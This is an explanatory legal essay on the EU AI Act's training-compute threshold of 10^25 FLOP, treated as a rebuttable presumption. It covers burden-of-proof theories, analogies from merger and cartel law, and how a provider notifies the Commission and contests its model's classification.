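# Thresholds as rebuttable presumptions in AI regulation

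## Numerical thresholds and the duties they trigger

Some AI laws reserve their strictest duties for models above a numerical threshold, usually set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must test it for large-scale risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, or face fines.

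A legislature that writes a computation threshold into law must also decide whether the threshold is conclusive or creates a rebuttable presumption. Under a rebuttable presumption, officials treat a model above the threshold as one of the most capable in existence unless its developer shows otherwise. The AI Act takes this approach and also lets officials designate individual models below the threshold. Computation is a crude proxy for what legislators worry about, so a developer with good evidence that the threshold misclassifies its model should be able to present it. The drawback is that officials must then weigh that evidence, and courts may have to review their decisions.

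### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. In training, computers run data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time. Each adjustment takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), named after the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part.

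FLOP measures the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs would take longer because chips fall well short of their peak speed.

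Developers estimate the total rather than counting operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding document in which the EU's executive explains how it reads this part of the Act, offer two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed they achieve on average. The other method starts from the model. For many large language models a good approximation is

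C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's line.

Even with the formulas, it is not obvious which compute to count. The Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities: the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of any private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A distilled model can therefore have abilities that its own count does not reflect. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because the research linking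 compute to performance concerns that run and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% when they wrote. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Under either method, some improvements that greatly increase a model's capabilities add little to its count.

Legislators still use training compute for two main reasons. First, a provider can estimate it before a large training run starts, because it has to reserve chips and money in advance, whereas nobody can yet test the model's abilities or count its users. Second, compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts its data, and better prediction tends to bring greater abilities. According to Heim and Koessler, compute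 is also inexpensive to calculate, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, and a high threshold spares small developers because compute is expensive.

Training compute is only a loose guide to how dangerous a model is. Any compute threshold will catch some models that pose little danger and miss some that pose a lot, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that other evidence should decide which safeguards a model needs. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, likewise calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

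### What the EU's line triggers

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source releases.

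The Act's upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it defines as a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, and the European Commission accepts in its Guidelines that this bar will rise as the best models improve. As a shortcut, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's online text of *Article 51*, current to July 2026, still has this original figure.

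Providers in the upper tier owe four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level arising from the model's development, release or use. They must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. Open-source providers get no exemption at this level. The Commission expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which it interprets as beginning with the main training run.

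The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), suggests what the upper tier is for. Its examples of large-scale harm include AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

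The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million; for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 101*, a breach must be intentional or negligent to be fined, and the Court of Justice of the European Union may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

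### Two models on either side of the line

Suppose two companies each train a model with 100 billion parameters. The models have the same design, train on equally good data, do equally well on every test, and will have the same number of users. One company stops training after 16.5 trillion tokens and the other after about 16.8 trillion. By the approximation above, their training compute comes to 0.99 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

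A company that trains a model with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, with a possible fine of 3% of turnover if it doesn't comply. Under the threshold alone, a company at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP has only the duties that every provider has. The arbitrariness objection to numerical thresholds is that they treat like cases differently, since no difference in danger between the two models explains the difference in duties.

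Measurement error makes this problem worse, because the European Commission lets providers use estimates that are accurate to within 30%, about fifteen times the gap between these two models. A company whose true figure is 1.01 × 10^25 could in good faith report anything from about 0.78 to 1.44 × 10^25, and its competitor could report almost the same range, so both might end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Rounding can change the result even when the estimate is perfect. The Guidelines call for two significant figures in the notification, so 1.01 × 10^25 is reported as 1.0 × 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold.

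Any threshold treats some nearly identical cases differently, and that alone is a weak objection. Someone who turns eighteen the day after an election misses the vote, but few people would prefer a test of political maturity. The objection is stronger against compute thresholds because compute can be a poor guide to capability even far from the line. A company might use 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a badly planned run and get a mediocre model. Another might get a formidable one from half of 10^25 FLOP by using better methods or distilling a good parent model.

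A right to rebut the presumption partly corrects the unequal treatment of two near-identical models on either side of the threshold. If neither model has high-impact capabilities, the company just above the threshold can in principle prove this and return to the lower tier, where its competitor already is. If both models have them, that company has no honest evidence with which to rebut the presumption, and equal treatment requires someone to move its competitor into the higher tier.

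### Three legal uses of a number

A numerical threshold can be a conclusive trigger, meaning that whether a duty applies depends only on the number, and no evidence can rebut the result. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, used one. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the models could do. Under such a rule, companies can dispute only the calculation. This makes the rule easy to administer and plan around, but the threshold remains arbitrary.

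A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as established once someone has shown another, unless the affected party shows otherwise. Lawyers call the fact shown the "basic fact" and the fact inferred from it the "presumed fact". Under the AI Act, the basic fact is that a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the presumed fact is that the model has high-impact capabilities. The provider may try to rebut the presumption, but it must produce the arguments and evidence that its model lacks those capabilities.

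Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but it does not presume that a model below that threshold is harmless. On its wording, a model at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP that has high-impact capabilities already belongs in the upper tier. However, a provider has to notify the Commission only when its model crosses the threshold, so such a model could easily go unnoticed.

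The weakest use of a number is as an indicative criterion, which a regulator says it will normally follow but which does not formally shift the burden of proof. The EU also uses one to indicate which models fall into the lower tier. The Act defines a general-purpose model in words, and a small company may struggle to tell whether its model has the required "significant generality". The Commission's Guidelines therefore say that a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, and a broadly capable model falls within it even if its training compute is below 10^23 FLOP.

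The European Commission first planned a stronger rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft the AI Office circulated in April, set a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for models that can generate text or images. Models above it would be presumed general-purpose, though the presumption was "rebuttable", and models below it would count as not general-purpose unless evidence pointed the other way. The July text raised the threshold tenfold and dropped the word "rebuttable". *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the two versions and notes that the final one no longer mentions legal presumptions. Another law firm, Freshfields, still wrote of models that "presumptively qualify" under the new criterion, while also calling it only indicative.

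The change makes no difference in clear cases such as the transcription model, which falls outside the definition under both versions. It should matter where the evidence is thin, because under a presumption doubt counts against whoever has to rebut it, while under an indicative criterion the Commission still has to be satisfied that the model fits the Act's definition. The change also has a plausible legal reason. The 10^25 presumption is in the Act itself, but the 10^23 figure appears only in guidelines that bind no provider, and it is doubtful that such a document could shift a burden of proof. The practical difference is probably small, since the Guidelines describe departures from the criterion as exceptional, and a provider above 10^23 FLOP that wants to stay out of the lower tier would be wise to have its evidence ready.

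### Designation

The AI Act can bring in the company at 0.99 × 10^25 only through designation, a decision by the Commission that a particular model falls under the stricter duties. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises it. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The factors it considers include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's degree of autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider's stricter duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. Because the number of users counts, designation can take account of a model's reach, which training compute does not measure.

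## How a presumption shifts the burden of proof

Officials need a presumption when they must act on a fact that they cannot easily establish. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit reduced presumptions to a single instruction in "On Presumption" (1983), which Mendonca restates in *Presunciones*: a decision-maker who has established p must proceed as if q were true, unless or until there is sufficient reason to believe that q is false. In the AI Act, p is the basic fact about training compute, and q is the presumed fact about capabilities.

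A presumption governs how a decision-maker acts and doesn't require them to believe the presumed fact. English-speaking legal systems have traditionally presumed that someone missing for seven years is dead. A judge may let the family inherit on that basis while suspecting that the person is living abroad. Likewise, a Commission official can treat a model as one of the most capable in existence without having an opinion on whether it is.

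A provider can contest either fact. If it shows that the compute figure is wrong, the presumption never arises. It can also accept the figure and offer evidence that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which is strictly the only one of the two that counts as rebuttal. Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different things, and what this evidence must achieve depends on which of them the presumption has shifted.

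### Producing evidence and persuading

The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to make a question worth deciding. According to Prakken and Sartor's *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, one common test is whether reasonable people could disagree about the answer on that evidence. A party that offers less loses the point before the decision-maker weighs the evidence. The burden of persuasion applies once all the evidence is in. The party that bears it must convince the decision-maker to the required standard, which in most civil cases means that its claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, that party loses.

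Prakken and Sartor also describe a "tactical" burden, which no law imposes. A party bears this burden whenever it would probably lose if the proceedings ended at that point, and the burden can shift between the parties many times. An indicative criterion, such as the Commission's 10^23 FLOP figure for the lower tier, creates at most a tactical burden.

Both classic accounts hold that a presumption shifts the burden of production, but they disagree about whether it also shifts the burden of persuasion. James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor of the late nineteenth century, thought it did not. He wrote in 1889 that such a rule "fixes the legal effect of a fact" (quoted in Matida 2016, *El derecho como punto de partida al concepto filosófico de presunción*). For example, a court treats a posted letter as delivered until someone offers evidence that it never arrived. The presumption then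 no longer has any effect, and the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it at the start.

Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory, and it takes little evidence to rebut the presumption. The Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has said that sworn statements from a claimant and her lawyer that they never received an official notice would be enough.

Edmund Morgan, who taught at Harvard some decades later, argued that a presumption should also shift the burden of persuasion, so that the opponent must convince the court that the presumed fact is untrue. Supporters of this view argue that lawmakers create presumptions for the same reasons of fairness, policy and probability that guide how they allocate the burden of proof, and that a single sworn denial does not remove those reasons.

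US federal law mostly follows Thayer. According to *Federal Rule 301*, a chapter of a legal treatise, the Supreme Court proposed a rule on Morgan's model and Congress amended it. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party that already had it unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. Congress can therefore write a Morgan presumption into a particular law. Prakken and Sartor, who model presumptions in formal logic, regard most of this dispute as a matter of legal policy that logic cannot settle.

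### A borderline model

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and asks the Commission to leave it in the lower tier. In the company's tests, the model scores well below the best models in mathematics and programming, and close to them in biology. The Commission's experts reply that the company tested the model carelessly and that better prompting would have raised the scores. Nobody can repeat the tests in time. An official who weighs this evidence cannot say which side is more likely to be right.

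If the company had submitted nothing, its model would be in the upper tier on either account. But reasonable people could accept the company's results, so on Thayer's account the presumption is gone and the Commission must show that the model has high-impact capabilities. Because the evidence is evenly balanced, the Commission fails and the model goes into the lower tier. On Morgan's account, the company must persuade the official that the model doesn't have those capabilities. It fails for the same reason, so the model stays in the upper tier.

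The compute figure still counts as evidence after the presumption drops out. Prakken and Sartor explain this with an Italian tax rule, which presumes that a sale of a house between spouses is a gift. If the husband proves that his wife paid the full price by cheque, the presumption no longer applies. But the marriage is still ordinary evidence of a gift, since spouses more often give each other things than sell them, and the tax office may rely on it alongside anything else it finds. Training compute is ordinary evidence in the same way, so the official in the example must give the 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP its natural weight before reaching the verdict of "even".

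On the ordinary civil standard, Thayer's and Morgan's accounts give different results only when the evidence is exactly balanced, which is presumably rare. They differ more often if the law requires stronger proof from the provider. Suppose the provider must show a 75% likelihood that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the evidence supports only 60%. The model probably does not belong in the upper tier, but it stays there on this stricter version of Morgan's account and leaves on Thayer's. The word "manifestly" in the Commission's Guidelines suggests a demanding standard of this sort.

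### Why have a presumption at all

Ullmann-Margalit gave three kinds of reason for adopting a presumption, which Matida sets out with their original examples. The most obvious is probability. People who have been missing for seven years are usually dead, so requiring direct proof each time would be wasteful. Compute thresholds also rest partly on probability, but this justification weakens over time. The bar for high-impact capabilities rises while the figure of 10^25 stays fixed, so if leading developers keep using more compute, a model just above the threshold becomes less and less likely to be among the best.

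Ullmann-Margalit thought that the relative harm of the possible errors matters more than probability, which is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a presumption. Prakken and Sartor say that most defendants are guilty, but courts still presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

Salop (2015), in *The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions*, treats legal presumptions as a problem in decision theory, in which lawmakers weigh the costs of both kinds of error along with the cost of getting better evidence. The simplest version of that calculation shows how a presumption can run against the odds. Let h be the probability that a model above the line has high-impact capabilities, M the expected harm of leaving such a model in the lower tier, and F the cost of putting an ordinary model in the upper one. Treating every model above the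 line as high-impact then does less damage than treating none of them that way if h × M > (1 − h) × F, which is the same as

h > F / (F + M)

If a missed model does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the presumption is worth having whenever h exceeds 10%. Nobody can put reliable numbers on M or F for AI, and M is especially speculative, so a legislature can't use the formula to set the threshold. But the formula does show that a provider can't rebut the presumption just by pointing out that most models above 10^25 FLOP are harmless.

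When a threshold is rebuttable, a provider that can prove its model is ordinary pays for that proof instead of for years of compliance. If the proof is cheaper, the cost of wrongly covering an ordinary model (F) falls, and the legislature can justify a lower threshold than it could if the threshold were conclusive. This works only if ordinary models are exempted in practice and few dangerous models are exempted with them.

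Ullmann-Margalit's last reason is procedural convenience. When a passenger is injured on a train, the law may presume that the railway was negligent, simply because this is a useful starting point for the inquiry. It is useful because the railway has the maintenance records and employs the driver. An AI provider similarly holds the model, the training data and the results of its own tests, and officials would struggle to build a case without them.

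The choice between Thayer and Morgan depends partly on which of these reasons justifies the presumption. If its purpose is to make the provider produce its test results, it can safely disappear once the provider has done so. If it exists because the consequences of missing a model are so serious, it should survive the first contrary evidence, or else doubtful cases will be decided the way the legislature most wanted to avoid. A presumption based on probability falls somewhere in between, since the compute figure keeps its weight as evidence whether or not the presumption survives.

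### Conclusive presumptions as rules

If the AI Act allowed no rebuttal, it would conclusively presume that every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it would impose the Article 55 duties on every model with such capabilities. For models above the threshold, these two provisions would have the same effect as a single one imposing the duties on all of them, so no one would need to assess what a particular model could do.

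A conclusive presumption is therefore a substantive rule that determines who owes a duty, whereas a true presumption determines how a decision-maker should handle a fact in doubt. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, say that the "irrebuttable" presumptions found in law are not presumptions in the normal legal sense. A company can argue that its model is an exception to a rebuttable presumption, but if the presumption is conclusive, that argument is irrelevant and the company can object only that the legislature made a bad rule. The US Supreme Court upheld such objections in several constitutional cases in the 1970s.

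Such a rule is sometimes a good idea. American courts hold that price-fixing between competitors is illegal however reasonable the price, and the Supreme Court explained in 1958 that certain agreements are "conclusively presumed to be unreasonable" to avoid a long economic investigation. Salop thinks it makes sense to stop at the initial presumption when the decision-maker has strong grounds for it and further evidence would be costly, imperfect or easy to misread. Tests of AI capabilities often have all three problems, which is a serious argument for conclusive compute thresholds. But compute tracks capability only loosely, which makes it harder to show strong grounds for the initial presumption.

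### How much it takes to rebut

Courts can make a presumption much easier or harder to rebut without any change in the statute, and they have done both in US merger law. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Because that effect is difficult to predict, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a presumption in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). If a merger gives a firm an undue share of a market and makes the market significantly more concentrated, a court must block it unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that it is unlikely to harm competition. The merged bank in that case would have had at least 30% of its market.

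For some years hardly any company could meet this standard. In 1966 the Court undid a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together held 7.5% of the market, despite evidence of lively competition. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in dissent that the only consistency he could find in such cases was that "the Government always wins". Later research cast doubt on the early studies that had linked concentration to high profits. Salop believes this is probably why courts came to accept rebuttals more readily.

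Thomas (1990), in *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc*, shows how far the courts had moved. Clarence Thomas, then a federal appeals judge in Washington, was ruling on a case in which one maker of underground drilling rigs had acquired another. Their average market shares from 1986 to 1988 were 17.5% and 40.8%. The standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, rose from 2,878 to 4,303. The government's guidelines at the time treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

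The companies replied that the statistics were misleading. American buyers bought only 22 of these rigs in 1986 and 38 in 1988, so a single sale could move a firm's share by two to five percentage points. Each rig cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and buyers usually insisted on several confidential bids. Two new competitors had also entered the market in 1989. The court let the acquisition stand.

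The government had argued that the companies needed to make a "clear" showing that new competitors would arrive quickly and effectively. Thomas refused to require one. A company that must clearly disprove future harm has to persuade the court on the whole case, so a heavy enough burden of production becomes a burden of persuasion. Thomas also held that a company needs more rebuttal evidence when the initial case is more compelling. In 2001, the same court applied this sliding scale against companies whose merger would have reduced the number of baby food makers from three to two.

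The enforcement record suggests that concentration now raises suspicion about a merger but does not decide the case. Salop reports an analysis of internal Federal Trade Commission memoranda on mergers that raised concerns between 1993 and 2010. The agency challenged more than 75% of those with a combined market share of at least 60%, but only 32% of those with a share below 45%. These figures reflect officials' decisions about which cases to bring, so they provide little evidence of how often companies win in court.

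A compute threshold would be less arbitrary if the evidence needed to rebut the presumption increased with compute. The inference from compute to capability is weakest just above the threshold, so a provider at 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP would need only modest evidence to be treated like its near-identical competitor at 0.99 × 10^25, while a provider at 10^26 would need a great deal. Article 51 has a single threshold and does not vary the burden this way, though officials could still do so when they weigh the evidence.

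EU competition law has a presumption that is much harder to rebut. When a subsidiary joins a cartel, the European Commission can also fine a parent company that had decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. According to the National Law Review, an earlier ruling had left it unclear whether complete ownership was enough to presume such influence. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2009) in the case of the chemicals group Akzo Nobel confirmed that it was. European Sources Online explains that the Commission need only prove complete ownership, and the parent then has to show that its subsidiary acted independently on the market. Lexxion's *Akzo Nobel and Others v Commission* (2017) records a later judgment that applies the presumption to parents with "all or almost all" of a subsidiary's capital.

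Akzo Nobel had already failed to rebut the presumption before a lower court, the Court of First Instance (2007), which examined the links between the group's holding company and the subsidiaries involved in the cartel. Very few parent companies have rebutted it, according to the National Law Review, which cites Gosselin Group as one that did. Critics call the presumption irrebuttable in practice. The dissertation *The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice?* (2018) describes it as only "allegedly rebuttable".

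A company that owns all of another can nearly always direct it. If real exceptions are rare, successful rebuttals should be rare too, so a low success rate doesn't prove the critics right. The kind of proof required is more troubling, because the parent must prove the negative claim that it did not use a power it plainly had. An AI provider faces a similar difficulty when it has to prove that its model lacks an ability, since the model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right way to bring the ability out.

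EU judges have at least required the Commission to explain why it rejects a company's evidence. Soulier Avocats, a law firm, describes a case in which the Commission had dismissed evidence from the industrial gas company Air Liquide as not "sufficient". The General Court ruled against the Commission for not giving its reasons. The judges did not decide whether the evidence was good enough, so Air Liquide won without having rebutted the presumption.

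## How a provider triggers and contests the EU presumption

A company that wants to contest its model's classification under the AI Act usually has to do so before the model exists. It must notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP, and large developers know this from their budgets before training starts. The company must submit any objections with the notification. Article 51 of the Act contains the presumption and Article 52 the procedure, but both are brief, and most of the detail is in the Commission's Guidelines. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the contest procedure as a key contribution of the Guidelines' July 2025 text. The April 2025 draft covered upper-tier models only where one company modifies another's model.

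An invented company can show how the procedure works. It plans a language model for Europe's smaller languages, with 120 billion parameters and 32 trillion training tokens. Texts in these languages are scarce, so many of the tokens are repeats. The usual approximation gives

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The company expects the model to learn less from repeated text than it would from fresh text. It thinks the model will be far less capable than the leading models, and it wants to stay in the lower tier.

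### Estimating and notifying

In its Guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run. The idea comes from the Act's explanatory text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces.

Suppose the company reserves 8,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and expects to achieve 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second. The run will take about 83 days and will cross the EU's threshold after about 36. The company knows all this when it signs the contract for the chips.

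The European Commission's *Article 52* (online text as of July 2026) requires the company to give notice "without delay" and at most two weeks after it learns that its model will meet the requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which mainly governs model evaluations and fines, sets the start of this period as the next working day. If the company finishes its estimate on a Friday, the two weeks begin on Monday.

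The European Commission expects a provider to notify it as soon as the provider can reasonably foresee that its model is likely to cross the compute threshold, so claiming to be unsure doesn't justify a delay. A provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because any later fine-tuning it does adds to the total. If a model finishes its main run at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and its provider then plans another 0.2 × 10^25 of training, the provider must notify the Commission once it has made that plan.

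A company that modifies someone else's model can also trigger the duty if the original model has high-impact capabilities and the modification uses enough compute to make the company a provider in its own right. The European Commission sets that threshold at more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

In a short notification, the provider gives its compute figure and explains how it estimated it, including any approximations. The company in the example reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and files through EU SEND, the secure platform that the European Commission requires on its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The company has no prospect of successfully disputing the basic fact, since even a 30% error would leave it well above the threshold.

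If a provider fails to notify the European Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out and fine the provider for the omission. The upper-tier duties apply from the day the model met the condition, so the provider may have breached those as well.

Article 52(1) leaves some doubt about who has to notify. It refers to models that meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities, and does not mention compute. Read literally, it would require a provider at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP to notify if its model matched the best in the world. Under the Commission's narrower reading, only the compute threshold and the rule on modified models trigger notification, unless the Commission adopts further rules. Recital 112 supports this reading because it links the two-week limit to the requirements "that lead to the presumption". The narrower reading is also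 more practical, because a company can check a compute figure far more easily than it can rank its unfinished model against everyone else's.

### From compute to capabilities to systemic risk

A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(2), and a model with those capabilities is classified in the upper tier, as a model with systemic risk, under Article 51(1). A provider can therefore argue either that its model is not among the most advanced or that it presents no systemic risk, however advanced it is.

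Article 52(2) seems to provide only for the risk argument. It lets a provider show that "exceptionally", although its model "meets that requirement", the model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The requirement is again the condition in Article 51(1)(a), that the model has high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, then, a provider cannot use Article 52(2) to argue that its model lacks those capabilities.

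The European Commission relies on the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A model without those capabilities cannot present systemic risk as the Act defines it, so a provider can argue under Article 52(2) that its model lacks them. Recital 111 offers another route to the same result. Under that recital, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to present systemic risks, with no separate step for capabilities. If Article 52(2) works the same way, "that requirement" in its text means the threshold. Some reading of this kind must be right, because otherwise a provider could contest everything except the high-impact capabilities that the Act presumes.

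To argue that its model presents no systemic risk, a provider would have to address the rest of the definition. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. A provider might concede that its model matches the best models at mathematics and translation, but argue that it is too weak in biology, chemistry and programming to cause harm on that scale. The European Commission accepts in its FAQ that a provider may argue that its model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons" than a lack of capability, but gives no example of a reason that would succeed.

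A provider contesting the presumption cannot rely on safety measures, whether it has already taken them or only plans to. The European Commission reasons that a model with such measures still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The measures can count towards the provider's duties under Article 55, but they cannot release it from those duties. This seems right, because a provider that left the systemic-risk tier because of its safeguards would then be free to drop them.

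A safety measure is sometimes hard to distinguish from a characteristic of the model. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, the model still has the knowledge, and the refusals are clearly a safeguard. If the company instead removes the relevant papers from the training data, the model may never acquire the ability. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on capabilities, so a company that filters its data would do better to argue from capabilities, by showing what its model cannot do. A small user base is harder to classify. Reach is part of the definition of systemic risk, but it is an odd characteristic of a model because the company can change it very quickly.

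### Whether capability alone is enough

The Act does not clearly settle whether high-impact capabilities alone put a model in the upper tier. Article 51(1) suggests that they do, because having them is one of two alternative conditions for classification and the article doesn't require separate proof of risk. The European Commission follows this reading in its Guidelines, which place a model in the upper tier as soon as it meets either condition.

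The opposing argument is that capability alone does not decide the classification. The definition of systemic risk includes requirements about market impact and spread that a highly capable model might not meet, and it would be strange to label a model "with systemic risk" when it demonstrably has none. Article 52(2) also supports this reading. Its literal wording covers models that have high-impact capabilities but present no systemic risk, and it would have no purpose if such models had to stay in the upper tier anyway.

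The provisions fit together best if high-impact capabilities create their own presumption of systemic risk. A model with these capabilities then enters the upper tier automatically, without officials having to prove that it is risky, and its provider can get it out by showing that the usual connection between capability and risk is missing. The Commission comes close to this view when it writes that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks but that there may be exceptions.

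Whether capability alone is enough for classification affects a provider's duties while it waits for a decision. If it is enough, the provider of a capable but harmless model must meet the upper-tier duties until the Commission releases it from them. If systemic risk is a separate condition, the model never belonged in the upper tier, and the provider could use that as a defence against a fine for the months it spent waiting. The Guidelines cannot settle the question, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

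### How much the provider has to show

The European Commission places on the provider the burden of "adducing evidence" against the presumption. When it assesses an argument about a model's capabilities, it will ask whether the provider has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". This wording resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act, an earlier law on large platform companies.

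Under this test, a provider has to call the presumption into question, which means raising doubts about it and takes less than disproving it. The burden of adducing evidence also sounds like Thayer's burden of production. But the doubts must be manifest. An official who finds the evidence evenly balanced has doubts, though hardly manifest ones, so the model would stay in the upper tier, as it would on Morgan's account.

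The Act's wording is closer to Morgan. Article 52(2) requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks. Under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" its point. Because of the "and", a provider whose arguments are well documented but fall short of proof might claim that only half of the condition for rejection is met. The Commission would presumably answer that arguments are not sufficiently substantiated unless they demonstrate what the provider set out to show. That reading seems more natural, but no court has ruled on it.

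The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, so a provider whose arguments were rejected could tell a court that the Commission had added a requirement the legislature left out. Winning this point might gain the provider little, since the Act would still require it to "demonstrate" its claim. The Commission applies "manifestly" only to the capability argument. It has stated no separate test for the risk argument, so the Act's own wording applies there.

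The European Commission says it will also consider how far a model's training compute exceeds the threshold. This is a sliding scale like the one Judge Thomas applied to mergers, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to rebut the presumption than one whose model was trained with 2.3 × 10^25.

The Commission will also consider how far the compute figure indicates that a model is among the most advanced, which could help the company in the example. If the leading models had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the company's total would be more than twice the legal threshold but only about a ninth of theirs. The comparison with the leading models is better evidence of whether the model has high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines these relative to the best existing models. The company should therefore include any public estimates it can find of its competitors'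 compute.

The Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A provider that notifies before training must therefore compare a forecast of its future model with today's best models. This puts the provider at a disadvantage because the comparison leaves out the progress that leading models will probably make before the new model is released, perhaps nine months later.

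A provider contesting the presumption has no official test to rely on. Under Article 51, evaluators should assess high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission is to specify these in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which it can also use to change the compute threshold. Until it specifies the tests, a provider has to show that its model falls short of the standard without knowing which tests count or what score would be low enough.

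In the meantime, the European Commission asks providers to include in their notification whatever they know about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises them to describe other factors that affect capabilities, such as the model's architecture, the number of training examples, the training techniques, the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once. The company in the example trains several small versions of its model, uses their scores to forecast those of the full-size model and submits the forecasts. It also explains how often its training data repeat, since this is its main reason for expecting a mediocre result.

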